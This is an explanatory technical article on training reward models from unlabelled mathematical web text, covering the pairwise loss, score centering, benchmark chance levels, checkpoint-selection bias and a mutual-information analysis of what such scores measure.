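# Training reward models on unlabelled web text without human preference labels: methods, evidence and failures

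## What a reward model is and why one might be trained without preference labels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use reward models to steer language models, including chatbots, toward answers people like. They normally train them on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, labelled by a person or another model to show which is better. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper method that needs no such labels. They trained reward models on raw web pages, treating the text that actually follows a passage as the better response and text from elsewhere as the worse one. It is far from obvious that a score learned this way measures quality.

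### How a reward model learns from pairs

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. RLHF uses a learned score because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or well-phrased answer, while most people can look at two answers and pick one. Lambert adds that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other.

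A reward model is a language model with a different final layer. The pretrained network, or backbone, converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). An ordinary language model uses the final token's list to predict the next token. A reward model instead multiplies each number in that list by a learned weight and adds the results to get a single score, s. The layer containing these weights is called the head.

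For each preference pair the model scores both responses, and a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts the two scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the model assigns the recorded preference a probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability assigned to the wrong outcome, so pairs the model already ranks correctly with high confidence have little effect on training.

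The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Add 100 to both and they become 102.0 and 100.5, but the difference is still 1.5, so the loss does not change. Since the two responses in a pair share a prompt, the added constant c can also vary from prompt to prompt, because (s_chosen + c) − (s_rejected + c) = s_chosen − s_rejected. A model could score every answer to one question near 100 and every answer to another near −3 and still fit its training data perfectly. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a follow-up on images and captions by an overlapping team, that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. This kind of training therefore provides no basis for a rule such as "publish any answer above 0.8".

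### What people do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, leaving the policy unchanged. The arbitrary constant in the scores is the same for all N answers because they share a prompt, so it doesn't affect which one is kept. However, a bad answer can be kept if the reward model scores it far too high, and a larger N gives more chances for such an error.

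Training the policy goes further, because the scores then change its weights. Fan and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe as a way to avoid the second large network that older methods needed to estimate how well the policy should be doing. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each with the rest:

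advantage of answer i = (score of i − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Four answers scoring 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, with a limit on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy. Here too, subtracting the mean removes the prompt's constant. But if the scores in a group differ only by tiny, meaningless amounts, dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences as large as meaningful ones, and the policy learns from noise.

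### RewardBench and its chance levels

Running these procedures for every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually start with a fixed test such as *RewardBench* (2024). Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and a reward model passes if it scores the chosen response higher. Guessing therefore gets 50% on average. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the benchmark has 2,985 prompts and 5,970 responses. Its items are grouped into Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning, and include pairs of working and buggy code and prompts that a model should or should not refuse.

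*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. Its six domains are Focus (495 prompts), Factuality (475), Safety (450), Math (183), Precise Instruction Following (160) and Ties (102). Outside Ties, each item has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. A Precise Instruction Following item might ask for an answer without the letter u and supply one response that complies and three that don't. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a later paper on AI judges, used only the 1,763 four-answer items, about 95% of the benchmark.

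Ties instead uses questions with several good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it earns further credit if the gap between the two sets is wider than the spread among the correct answers. Ties has no simple guessing rate, so the chance level for the whole benchmark is approximate. Fan and colleagues measured it by putting five different random heads on a 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone with no reward training. The average score was about 26%, with a 95% interval from 22.3% to 29.7%. A model that scores 36% on version 2 has therefore probably learned something, although the same score on version 1 would be below the 50% expected from guessing.

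The overall score on version 2 averages the six domain scores equally, regardless of how many items each domain has, so one Precise Instruction Following item moves the total three times as far as one Focus item. One percentage point on Math equals about two questions.

A higher benchmark score does not always mean better results in real use. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models through best-of-16 selection on seven tasks and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the average result. The score was a weaker predictor of results in policy training. In runs with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, but top scorers often failed to improve the policy when they had been trained from a different starting model, even if both starting models were fine-tuned from the same Llama base model. Version 1 scores are now less reliable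 predictors. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports a negative correlation between these scores and the results of RLHF among the strongest models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the paper behind a widely used family of labelled reward models, found that raising the version 1 score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve scores on other benchmarks.

### The case for doing without labels

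Cost is usually the first reason given for training without preference labels. Fan and colleagues estimated what it would cost to rebuild ten public preference datasets, which together hold 848,965 pairs, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They assumed prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Generating two responses for every pair would cost about $3,700. Having a single AI judge pick the better one would cost $1,979, or less than a quarter of a cent per judgment.

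This cost estimate is on the low side because it allows the judge only 40 tokens of output per pair, enough for a verdict and a few words of explanation. If the judge wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, labelling would cost roughly $10,000. Even at that price, a team that already trusts AI judges has little financial reason to give them up.

Human labels cost much more. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI label costs less than a cent. At $1 each, human labels for the same 848,965 pairs would cost about $850,000, more than 400 times the AI bill. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI one. *HRLAIF* (2024) reported ¥6.3 for three people to label one pair, and ¥0.32 for an AI to handle a prompt with nine responses, which contain 36 possible pairs.

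Labelling costs grow with the size of the dataset. Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million curated pairs. One AI verdict on each pair would cost about $61,000 at Fan and colleagues' average rate, and one human verdict on each would cost $26 million at $1 per verdict. Liu and colleagues' actual costs differed because they started from public datasets and had people check a small part under a strict protocol, while AI judges and reward models handled the rest. Based on their experiments, they attribute part of the result to the human checking, so cheap verdicts cannot simply replace careful ones.

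Because web text is already written, using it also saves the cost of writing responses, which discussions of labelling costs tend to miss. At $3,700, this is the larger item in Fan and colleagues' estimate.

Even when AI labels are affordable, they may be biased. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences are consistent and biased. More data reduces the effect of noise but not of bias, so an AI judge that favours its own style of writing will favour it in every batch. A statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this formally. AI feedback replaces the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that the judge does, and any difference between the two enters the training objective.

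Human annotators also disagree, because their tastes differ, they are inconsistent, or they make mistakes. Lambert reproduces a case in which ChatGPT asked a user to choose between two answers with almost the same content. Whichever answer the user picks is recorded as the better one. Developers can pay several people to label each pair, as *HRLAIF* did, but that multiplies the cost. Raw text needs no annotators, but it is still a noisy signal, because a passage usually has many acceptable continuations and the page contains only one. Fan and colleagues call their signal noisier than curated preference data.

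The third reason is that people cannot judge some work well. Yang and colleagues note that human evaluation becomes more expensive as a model's reasoning gets longer and its tasks involve more steps, and that near or beyond expert level, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors. This problem will probably outlast the other two, because more money or more annotators would not solve it. Raw text is also less certain to solve this problem than the others. Training on web pages removes the need for people to judge a model's answers, but people wrote most of those pages, and what they wrote may be wrong where they cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

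### Three things "no labels" can mean

Papers use phrases like "unsupervised" and "without human labels" for quite different training setups. In the strictest, the training data is only raw text, such as the web pages Fan and colleagues used or the captions in Li and colleagues' main experiments, where the model is trained to score a web caption above an altered copy of it. Li and colleagues still used a labelled benchmark to choose which layer of the backbone the head takes as input, and in a later experiment they replaced the altered captions with verdicts from automatic checkers.

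In a looser sense, "without preference labels" includes training on data that people left for their own reasons, such as readers' votes on forum answers. This data is free to whoever collects it because nobody hired annotators. But a vote is still a human judgement about quality, or at least about what the voter liked, so a reward model trained on votes has human supervision that one trained on continuations alone lacks.

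In the third arrangement, a model writes the labels. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback". A language model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle from a written list, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. This produces a large number of labelled pairs without a person labelling any of them, although people wrote the principles and the model that judges the answers was itself trained on human data.

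Even the strictest setup starts from a pretrained backbone. Two of the four backbones that Fan and colleagues used, both from the Qwen2.5 family, had been instruction-tuned before reward training began. A high score from such a model may partly reflect that earlier tuning, so the comparison with the same backbone and a random, untrained head is very important.

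## Training on real continuations against continuations from other passages

Fan and colleagues call their method reward-based scaling. During training, it pairs each passage's real continuation with continuations from other passages in the same batch. Fan and colleagues cite as precedent pretraining methods such as ELECTRA (2020), in which a network learns to tell original text from text with some words replaced. ELECTRA does not score responses to a prompt, so it supports only the general premise that unannotated text can teach a model to discriminate.

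### From web pages to pairs

The procedure joins the documents into one stream of tokens and cuts it into 1,536-token chunks. It then splits each chunk into a 512-token prefix, used as the prompt, and a 1,024-token continuation, used as the response.

These cuts ignore document boundaries. A chunk can start in the middle of one web page and end in the next, and if the first page ends near token 512, the "real" continuation is mostly from a different page. Training then rewards the model for joining two unrelated texts. The cuts also fall in the middle of sentences, which turned out to help.

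The continuation used as a response is whatever comes next on the page. Sometimes that is an answer, but often it is another exercise or website boilerplate. Fan and colleagues print two sample pages. One starts with a word problem about the height of a room whose floor measures 24 by 48 feet and whose space diagonal is 56 feet. The answer, 16 feet, comes straight after the question, followed by a request to report spelling mistakes and ten more problems, nearly all about boxes and rooms. The other page is a forum thread in which one user asks what the physicist Richard Feynman meant by "no first-order change" in the time light takes to travel, and another replies with a Taylor series.

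Fan and colleagues describe the split as a random breakpoint, but the experiments they report use fixed lengths of 512 and 1,024 tokens. The breakpoint still falls at an arbitrary place in the text, because the stream was cut into chunks without regard to content. Making every continuation the same length also prevents a model from finding the match by length alone. If the breakpoint varied within a 1,536-token chunk, a 400-token prefix would always belong to a 1,136-token continuation, and a model could match them by adding up lengths without reading the text.

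Next, the reward model scores every prefix in the batch with every continuation. A batch of B chunks gives a B × B grid of scores, with prefixes as rows and continuations as columns. The scores on the diagonal are for the real pairings and count as chosen, and the rest count as rejected. At a batch size of 32, each continuation is chosen once and rejected 31 times, so 32 of the 1,024 scores are chosen and 992 are rejected.

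Fan and colleagues argue that continuations from other passages make useful negatives because they come from the same mathematical corpus. They tend to share the real continuation's topic, formatting and vocabulary, so the reward model should not be able to identify them by style alone.

The labels require no human work, but scoring takes a lot of compute. A batch of 32 chunks holds about 49,000 tokens. Scoring all 1,024 combinations of prefix and continuation separately means running about 1.6 million tokens through the model, because the model has to process each continuation again after every prefix.

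### The loss for one row

The training loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each row of the grid. Write s(p_i, r_j) for the score of continuation j after prefix i:

L_BT = (1/B) Σ_i [ 1/(B − 1) Σ_{j≠i} −log σ( s(p_i, r_i) − s(p_i, r_j) ) ]

The inner sum averages the losses from comparing the real continuation of prefix i with each continuation from another passage. The outer sum averages over the prefixes.

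In a batch of three, if the model gives the first prefix's real continuation a score of 1.0 and the two borrowed ones 0.2 and −0.5, the differences are 0.8 and 1.5. These give losses of 0.371 and 0.201, and the row's loss is their mean, 0.286. A model that scored all three texts equally would have a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

The first comparison has more influence on the next update because the model is less sure of it, as with ordinary preference pairs. As training goes on, a growing share of the learning comes from the borrowed continuations that still look plausible after the prefix.

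### Keeping the scores near zero

All the comparisons in this loss stay within one row, so a constant added to a whole row changes nothing, just as with ordinary preference pairs. To hold the scores in place, Fan and colleagues add a penalty on their squares, called score centering:

L_center = (1/B) Σ_i [ s(p_i, r_i)² + 1/(B − 1) Σ_{j≠i} s(p_i, r_j)² ]

L = L_BT + c · L_center, with c = 0.01

For the row above, the penalty is 1.0² plus the mean of 0.2² and (−0.5)², or 1.145. It is multiplied by 0.01, so it adds only 0.011 to the loss. If every score in the row were 100 points higher, the Bradley–Terry part of the loss would still be 0.286, but the penalty would add about 202.

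The penalty is smallest when the real continuation's score is as far above zero as the borrowed ones' average score is below it. Lowering all three scores by 0.425 achieves this, giving 0.575 for the real continuation and −0.225 and −0.925 for the borrowed ones, which average −0.575. On the training text, zero is therefore roughly the midpoint between the scores of real and borrowed continuations.

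Fixing the midpoint between chosen and rejected scores cannot by itself raise a RewardBench 2 score, because the benchmark only compares answers to the same prompt. Any improvement from centering must come from its other effect, limiting the gap between the two scores. Centering has both effects because it penalizes the square of each score separately. Penalizing the square of their sum would fix the midpoint without limiting the gap.

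The penalty limits how far the gap between the two scores can grow. Suppose the model separates every pair equally well, scoring the chosen text +m/2 and the rejected text −m/2. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss widens the gap at a rate of σ(−m), which shrinks as m grows, while the gradient of the penalty narrows it at a rate of 0.01m. The two balance at a gap of about 3.4. Without the penalty, the model could always lower its loss a little by widening the gap on pairs it already ranks correctly. Fan and colleagues wanted to avoid large scores on inherently noisy data.

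In Fan and colleagues' validation curves, centering has the expected effect. It keeps the sum of the chosen and rejected scores close to zero, and the gap between them settles at around 4, close to the simple calculation. Without centering, the gap is much larger. In both runs the gap levels off after 1.5 to 2 million tokens, or 30 to 40 updates at a batch size of 32. But they report that benchmark scores kept improving over the full 11 million tokens, so the gap between real and borrowed continuations is a poor guide to when to stop training.

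Fan and colleagues also ran Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on labelled pairs, on a sample of their web pairs. It also scored the real continuations higher, again by about 4 on average. So a model trained on preference labels already gives higher scores to text that belongs with its prompt. But a model that can detect mismatched text may still be unable to rank two relevant answers.

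In the follow-up on images and captions, Li and colleagues deal with the floating constant differently, by comparing every real caption in a batch of eight with every altered caption in it, including those of other images. If all the scores for one image rose together, its altered caption would score higher than the real captions of other images, and the loss would increase. The comparisons therefore keep the scores for different images at a common level, and only a constant added to every score remains free.

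### The text and the settings

Fan and colleagues took their text from two collections of mathematical web pages, FineMath and InfiMM-WebMath, in versions released by Hugging Face. They used the subsets FineMath-4plus and InfiWebMath-4plus, which contain the higher-quality entries of each collection.

The researchers chose mathematics as a test case, and say the method should work on any web text. One reason was that mathematics makes it easy to tell which benchmark questions resemble the training text. The Math questions are close to it, while questions about refusing harmful requests are far from it. The researchers also concede that mathematical writing may suit the method slightly better than other prose, because each step constrains the next and leaves fewer reasonable continuations.

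Fan and colleagues trained on web text that had already been filtered for quality. According to the *FineMath* dataset card, Hugging Face started from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and filtered it with a classifier trained on annotations by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The filter kept pages with clear explanations and step-by-step solutions in preference to advanced academic papers. It did not determine which continuation in a pair was treated as better, because both had passed it, so the comparisons themselves used no labels. Unfiltered web pages may not work as well.

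The four backbones were the base models Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fan and colleagues tried five learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ and chose 1 × 10⁻⁶ for all four models, held constant after a short warm-up. The centering weight was 0.01 throughout. The batch size was 32, except for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which used 8 because larger batches helped it little and required much more computation.

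Each run had a budget of 11 million tokens, or about 7,160 chunks if each chunk is counted once. That is enough for 224 updates at a batch size of 32. Each chunk serves as the prompt in 31 comparisons, for a total of about 222,000. At the Qwen model's batch size of 8, the same text gives about 50,000 comparisons. This count fits the data the team has shared on Hugging Face, where the *reward-scaling* page lists one FineMath set and one InfiWebMath set of 1,536-token chunks, each with about 7,000 rows.

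This is very little text by the standards of pretraining. Hugging Face's *FineMath datasets and ablation models* includes versions of Llama-3.2-3B, one of the same backbones, that the company trained further on 60 billion tokens to compare subsets of the data. That is more than 5,000 times as many tokens as Fan and colleagues used. Their 222,000 comparisons also all reuse the same 7,160 continuations, so their models saw far less varied text than the same number of separately written preference pairs would contain.

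### FineMath compared with InfiWebMath

Fan and colleagues tested several parts of the recipe by changing one at a time. The figures below are percentage-point gains on RewardBench 2 over the same model before reward training. "Other" combines the domains outside Math and Safety.

| Training run | Math | Safety | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiWebMath, with centering | 14.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
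| FineMath, with centering | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| FineMath, without centering | 16.9 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

FineMath scored higher than InfiWebMath in every column and 2.4 points higher overall, and its learning curve was steadier. Fan and colleagues conclude that higher-quality raw text produces a better reward model.

Their conclusion is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate quality. Both sets are the stricter subsets of their collections, and they may differ in the kinds of pages they contain as well as in quality. If FineMath has more worked exercises and InfiWebMath more forum threads, as the two printed samples suggest, the format could account for some of the gap. Training on the 3plus and 4plus versions of a single collection would have been a cleaner test. The gap is also small, amounting to three or four questions on Math (1.9 points) and four or five on Safety (one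 point).

Training on either corpus produced gains, however, and in both cases the largest gains were on Math. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on a peculiarity of one dataset.

### Gains measured at the peak

The rows with and without centering look contradictory because the uncentered run gained more on Math, Safety and the other domains, but less overall. Malik and colleagues weight the six domains equally, so no single model can be ahead on all of them and behind overall.

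This is because these are peak gains. During training, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test each one. A peak gain is the best score from any checkpoint minus the score at the start, and the best checkpoint can differ between columns.

On a benchmark with two domains, Math and Safety, a run could have one checkpoint that gains 10 points on Math and none on Safety, and another that gains 10 on Safety and none on Math. Its peak gain would be 10 in each domain, but each checkpoint would gain only 5 on average. A run whose best checkpoint gains 8 points in both domains would have a lower peak in each domain but a higher peak average gain.

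Something similar must have happened here. If "Other" is the plain average of the four remaining domains, the uncentred run's peak gains in each domain average 9.5 points, while its best single checkpoint gained 6.4. For the centred run, the figures are about 8.5 and 7.7. The uncentred run's domains therefore reached their best scores at more scattered times than the centred run's, or held them more briefly, which agrees with Fan and colleagues' description of its progress as uneven.

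The centred run scores 1.3 points higher overall, and the overall score is the one to go by because anyone using a reward model has to pick one checkpoint. The uncentred run's lead on Math and Safety means very little. Fan and colleagues list the centred run's gains as 16.1 on Math and 5.4 on Safety in the corpus comparison, but as 16.4 and 5.7 in the centering comparison. Against the second pair, the uncentred run leads by 0.5 points on Math and 0.2 on Safety, or about one question in each domain.

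The gains reported in the paper's abstract, up to 7.7 points overall and up to 16.1 on Math, may also come from different checkpoints. The checkpoint with the best overall score might therefore gain less than 16.1 points on Math.

A more basic problem with peak reporting is that it uses the test benchmark to choose the checkpoint. Scores vary a little between checkpoints for reasons unrelated to quality, so choosing the highest score tends to select a lucky checkpoint. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about 1.5 points above their true level on average. Even a run that had learned nothing would then show a gain, because the starting model is tested once and the trained model is tested ten times. In practice neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the effect is probably smaller, but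 it always inflates reported gains.

Luck of this size could account for much of a one- or two-point difference between two runs, but not for a 16-point gain on Math. Both runs benefit from the choice of checkpoint, and the run whose scores vary more benefits more. In the centering comparison that is the uncentred run, so comparing at a fixed stopping point might show a larger advantage for centering. But the hyperparameter table lists only one random seed for each backbone, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much of the 1.3-point difference would remain with a different seed. Best-of-N selection gives better support for centering, which made a larger difference there.

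The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of data and report results on another. Li and colleagues did this for their choice of layer. They chose the layer using a labelled benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, and then treated that benchmark as development data. To show that the method generalised, they relied on two other benchmarks that they had not used to make any choices.

They also measured how much selection could matter in their own setup by training heads with 540 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and the scaling factor in the loss. Choosing among these heads changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 percentage points. The heads were small linear layers on a frozen backbone, so the runs had little room to differ. Fan and colleagues' scores varied far more during training, so their choice of checkpoint matters more. Held-out web passages would not help much in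 choosing one, because the gap between real continuations and those from other passages levels off so early. Reporting the final checkpoint of the 11-million-token budget would be simpler and would avoid the choice.

Fan and colleagues report final results in one experiment, where they continue training on labelled preference pairs. When they use the reward model to train a policy, they again report the best result from five passes through the data. Their gains are therefore not directly comparable across experiments, even when measured on the same benchmark, RewardBench 2.

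## What this training rewards: fit between prompt and text, not quality

In this kind of training, the real continuation counts as the better response only because it followed the prefix, even when it is wrong or badly written. In an appendix, Li and colleagues work out what a reward model would learn from such comparisons if it had unlimited data and could represent any function. The result is a measure of how well a text fits its prompt, with no separate term for quality.

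### The score of an ideal model

The derivation assumes that the rejected text is chosen independently of the prompt, which is nearly true when it is borrowed from another passage. For a prompt x and two texts a and b, let p(a | x) be the probability that a follows x, and p(a) the probability of drawing a at random from the corpus. Training treats a as preferred to b when a is the real continuation and b is the borrowed one. The probability of that pairing is p(a | x) × p(b), and the probability of the opposite pairing is p(b | x) × p(a).

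Suppose a makes up 9% of the continuations of x and 3% of the corpus, while b makes up 1% and 2%. Then a beats b with probability 0.09 × 0.02 = 0.0018 and loses with probability 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so it wins six times as often as it loses. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model's predicted odds match these, which requires a score gap of log 6, or 1.79 (all logarithms here are natural). Giving each text a score of its own produces the same gap: log(0.09/0.03) = 1.10 for a and log(0.01/0.02) = −0.69 for b. Since this works for every pair of texts at once, the ideal score is

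s*(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y) + φ(x)

Here φ(x) is a constant for each prompt that the loss does not determine. The rest is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of prompt and response, which measures how much more likely the response is after this prompt than in general. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper on training one language model to imitate another, extends this to any source of rejected texts. The ideal score is then the logarithm of how many times more probable a text is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones.

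PMI is symmetric, so it also equals log p(x | y) − log p(x). For a fixed prompt x, log p(x) is constant, so ranking responses by PMI is the same as ranking them by how probable they make the prompt. A response that repeats the distinctive details of a question scores high, while a request to report spelling mistakes, which could follow almost anything, scores close to zero.

Fan and colleagues' centering penalty severely shrinks the ideal scores but keeps the order of responses to the same prompt. If knowing the prefix made each of the 1,024 tokens in a continuation 10% more likely, the PMI would be 1,024 × log 1.1, or about 98. But in their runs, the score gap between real and borrowed continuations settled at around 4.

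### Why quality cancels

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple model in which every text has a topic and is either correct or incorrect. The prompt affects which topic comes next, but the share of correct texts is the same everywhere. For example, a topic might have probability 0.9 after a given prompt and 0.3 in the whole corpus, while 80% of texts are correct.

| Text | Probability after this prompt | Probability in the corpus | Ratio | Ideal score |
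|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic, correct | 0.72 | 0.24 | 3 | 1.10 |
| On topic, incorrect | 0.18 | 0.06 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Off topic, correct | 0.08 | 0.56 | 1/7 | −1.95 |
| Off topic, incorrect | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1/7 | −1.95 |

The 80% appears in both probabilities for a correct text, and the 20% appears in both for an incorrect one, so each cancels in the ratio. The ideal model therefore gives the correct and incorrect versions of a text the same score, although it separates topics by about three points. A cleaner corpus would not help, because the figures would still cancel if 99% of texts were correct.

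The result changes if the rejected text is a copy of the original with its correctness flipped. The topic is then the same on both sides, and the correct version is the chosen one in 80% of comparisons. If Δ is the correct version's lead, the average loss is

0.8 × [−log σ(Δ)] + 0.2 × [−log σ(−Δ)]

This is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.8, which gives a lead of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or 1.39. The mislabelled fifth of the pairs shrinks the lead but does not reverse it. A cleaner corpus does help here, since the lead would rise to log 99, or 4.60, if 99% of the originals were correct.

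Flipping is an idealisation because it turns every wrong text into a right one, whereas changing a number in a wrong solution usually produces another wrong solution. Li and colleagues claim only that a reward model can learn one distinction from edits that it cannot learn from borrowed text in their example.

### When correctness depends on the prompt

Quality cancels out only if the share of correct texts is the same after every prompt. That may be roughly true of spelling, but not of answers to questions. For example, "16 feet" is the correct height for the room in the FineMath exercise but the wrong answer to most other exercises.

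Suppose exercises of this kind have 25 possible answers, each making up 4% of answers across the corpus. After this question, 80% of pages give the right answer, and the other 24 answers split the remaining 20% evenly. The right answer then has a PMI of log(0.80/0.04), or 3.00, and each wrong one has a PMI of about −1.57. An ideal model would score the right answer much higher without any label for correctness, because a right answer fits this question better than a wrong one. This may be one reason Fan and colleagues' largest gains were on Math.

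However, their training pairs rarely test this ability. The borrowed continuation usually concerns another problem and almost never contains the same solution with a different final number, so a model can pick out the real one without checking any arithmetic. The ideal score distinguishes 16 from 18, but a model can get very close to the lowest possible loss without learning that distinction.

Dependence on the prompt can also favour wrong answers. Go back to texts that are either correct or incorrect, and let the share of correct ones vary with the prompt. The correct version's lead is then

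log(odds of being correct after this prompt) − log(odds of being correct on this topic in general)

PMI compares a text's frequency after the prompt with its frequency in general. Suppose 80% of texts are correct in general. If 95% are correct after a careful prompt, the correct version scores higher by log 19 − log 4, or 1.56. If 75% are correct after a sloppier prompt, the incorrect version scores higher by log 4 − log 3, or 0.29, even though most of the real continuations are correct. This happens because errors are more common after that prompt (25%) than in general (20%).

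### Features that should not matter

A reward model can also learn to favour features that should be irrelevant, such as length. Li and colleagues report that the NeurIPS 2026 version of Fan and colleagues' paper has an invariance theorem that gives the weight of such a feature in the ideal score, and they restate the result for their own loss. Length has no effect on the ideal score if, among texts with the same content, chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution of lengths.

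Matching lengths overall is not enough, as their small counterexample shows. Suppose each text is about either A or B and is either short or long. Among chosen texts, 40% are short and about A, 10% are long and about A, 10% are short and about B, and 40% are long and about B. Among rejected texts, the short and long figures are swapped for each kind of content. Half the texts on each side are short, so the overall lengths match. But a short text about A is four times as common among the chosen texts as among the rejected ones, and a long text about A is a quarter as common. The ideal score is therefore higher for the short text about A than for the long one by log 16, or about 2.77, although the content is the same.

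Training on equal-length continuations, as Fan and colleagues do, does not teach the model to ignore length, because the loss does not depend on how the model would score texts of different lengths. Any length preference in the backbone or the randomly initialised head can survive training and affect scores on benchmarks, where answers differ in length. Measuring the correlation between score and length before and after training would show how much this matters.

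### What a real model may learn instead

The PMI formula also requires shared support, meaning that any text that can follow a prompt must have some chance of appearing as a negative, and vice versa. A finite corpus breaks this rule. Each prefix in Fan and colleagues' data has one recorded continuation, which never appears as its own negative, so a model with unlimited capacity could memorise the real pairs and keep widening the score gap between them and the mismatched ones. Li and colleagues' captions also break the rule, because a caption written for one image has essentially no chance of being a real caption for another. In practice, the penalty on scores, the limits of the network and the length of training determine where the scores end up.

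Li and colleagues could analyse their own model more closely because its only trainable part is a linear head on a frozen backbone. They subtract the backbone's representation of each rejected text from that of the chosen one and average the differences, giving more weight to pairs that the head is still likely to get wrong. With a simple penalty on the head's weights, the best head points in the direction of that average. Any feature that tends to differ between chosen and rejected texts can therefore affect the score, even if an ideal score would ignore it. The backbone also affects how the score relates to response length. With the same captions and kinds of edits, the correlation between the two was −0.57 for heads on a 2-billion-parameter backbone and +0.44 for heads on an 8-billion-parameter one.

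This analysis describes an idealised optimiser. Li and colleagues used AdamW, which they note can reach different weights, so they measure what their heads learned instead of deriving it. Fan and colleagues' models are even further from the theory because their training changed the backbone and lasted only a few hundred updates.

Outside the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, all four answers to a question are normally on topic, so a score that measured only topic would do little better than guessing. The large gain on Math therefore suggests that the models' scores measure something finer than topic. The models may have learned the kind of fit that makes 16 feet a better answer than 18, or reward training may have connected the score to a representation of coherent reasoning that the backbone learned in pretraining. Both explanations may be true, and benchmark accuracy alone cannot distinguish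 them.

### Real text is not always good text

An obvious objection to this approach is that people write false and hateful things, and the real continuation of a hateful passage may well be more hate. Scoring by PMI makes this worse. Suppose 1% of a corpus is hateful, but half of the text that follows hateful passages is. After such a passage, hateful text has a PMI of log(0.50/0.01), or 3.91, and everything else has log(0.50/0.99), or −0.68. The two are equally common there, but hateful text scores much higher because it is rare in the corpus overall. A user who asks a chatbot a hostile question would be better served by an answer that isn't hostile.

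When rejected continuations are borrowed from the same filtered pages as the real ones, they are just as likely to be correct, which is why the 80% cancelled earlier. Filtering therefore improves both sides of the comparison. This weakens one possible defence of web text, that the real continuation is better than a random alternative on average because filtered pages are mostly correct.

The reply works better when correctness depends on the prompt. In the example with 25 answers, if errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the right answer leads each of them by 2.33 when 30% of pages get it right, by 3.58 at 60%, by 4.56 at 80% and by 7.77 at 99%. Mathematical slips often scatter this way, but popular misconceptions concentrate on one wrong answer. If 60% of pages repeat the same mistake and 40% give the right answer, the mistake leads by log 1.5, or 0.41. Filtering can also remove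 hateful passages, so that the model never trains on prefixes where more hate is the best fit.

Fan and colleagues' comparison of FineMath with InfiWebMath cannot show how much correctness matters. A more direct experiment would add errors to a known share of the solutions in one corpus and test whether benchmark scores fall as that share grows. Running it with both borrowed and edited negatives would be even more informative, because under the theory context-free errors should matter only for the edited ones.

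### Scoring text with an ordinary language model

An ordinary language model can compute PMI without a reward model. It assigns a probability to every token, given the text before it. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities over a response gives the response's log-likelihood, log p(response | prompt). Running the model again without the prompt gives an estimate of log p(response), and subtracting this from the first value gives the PMI.

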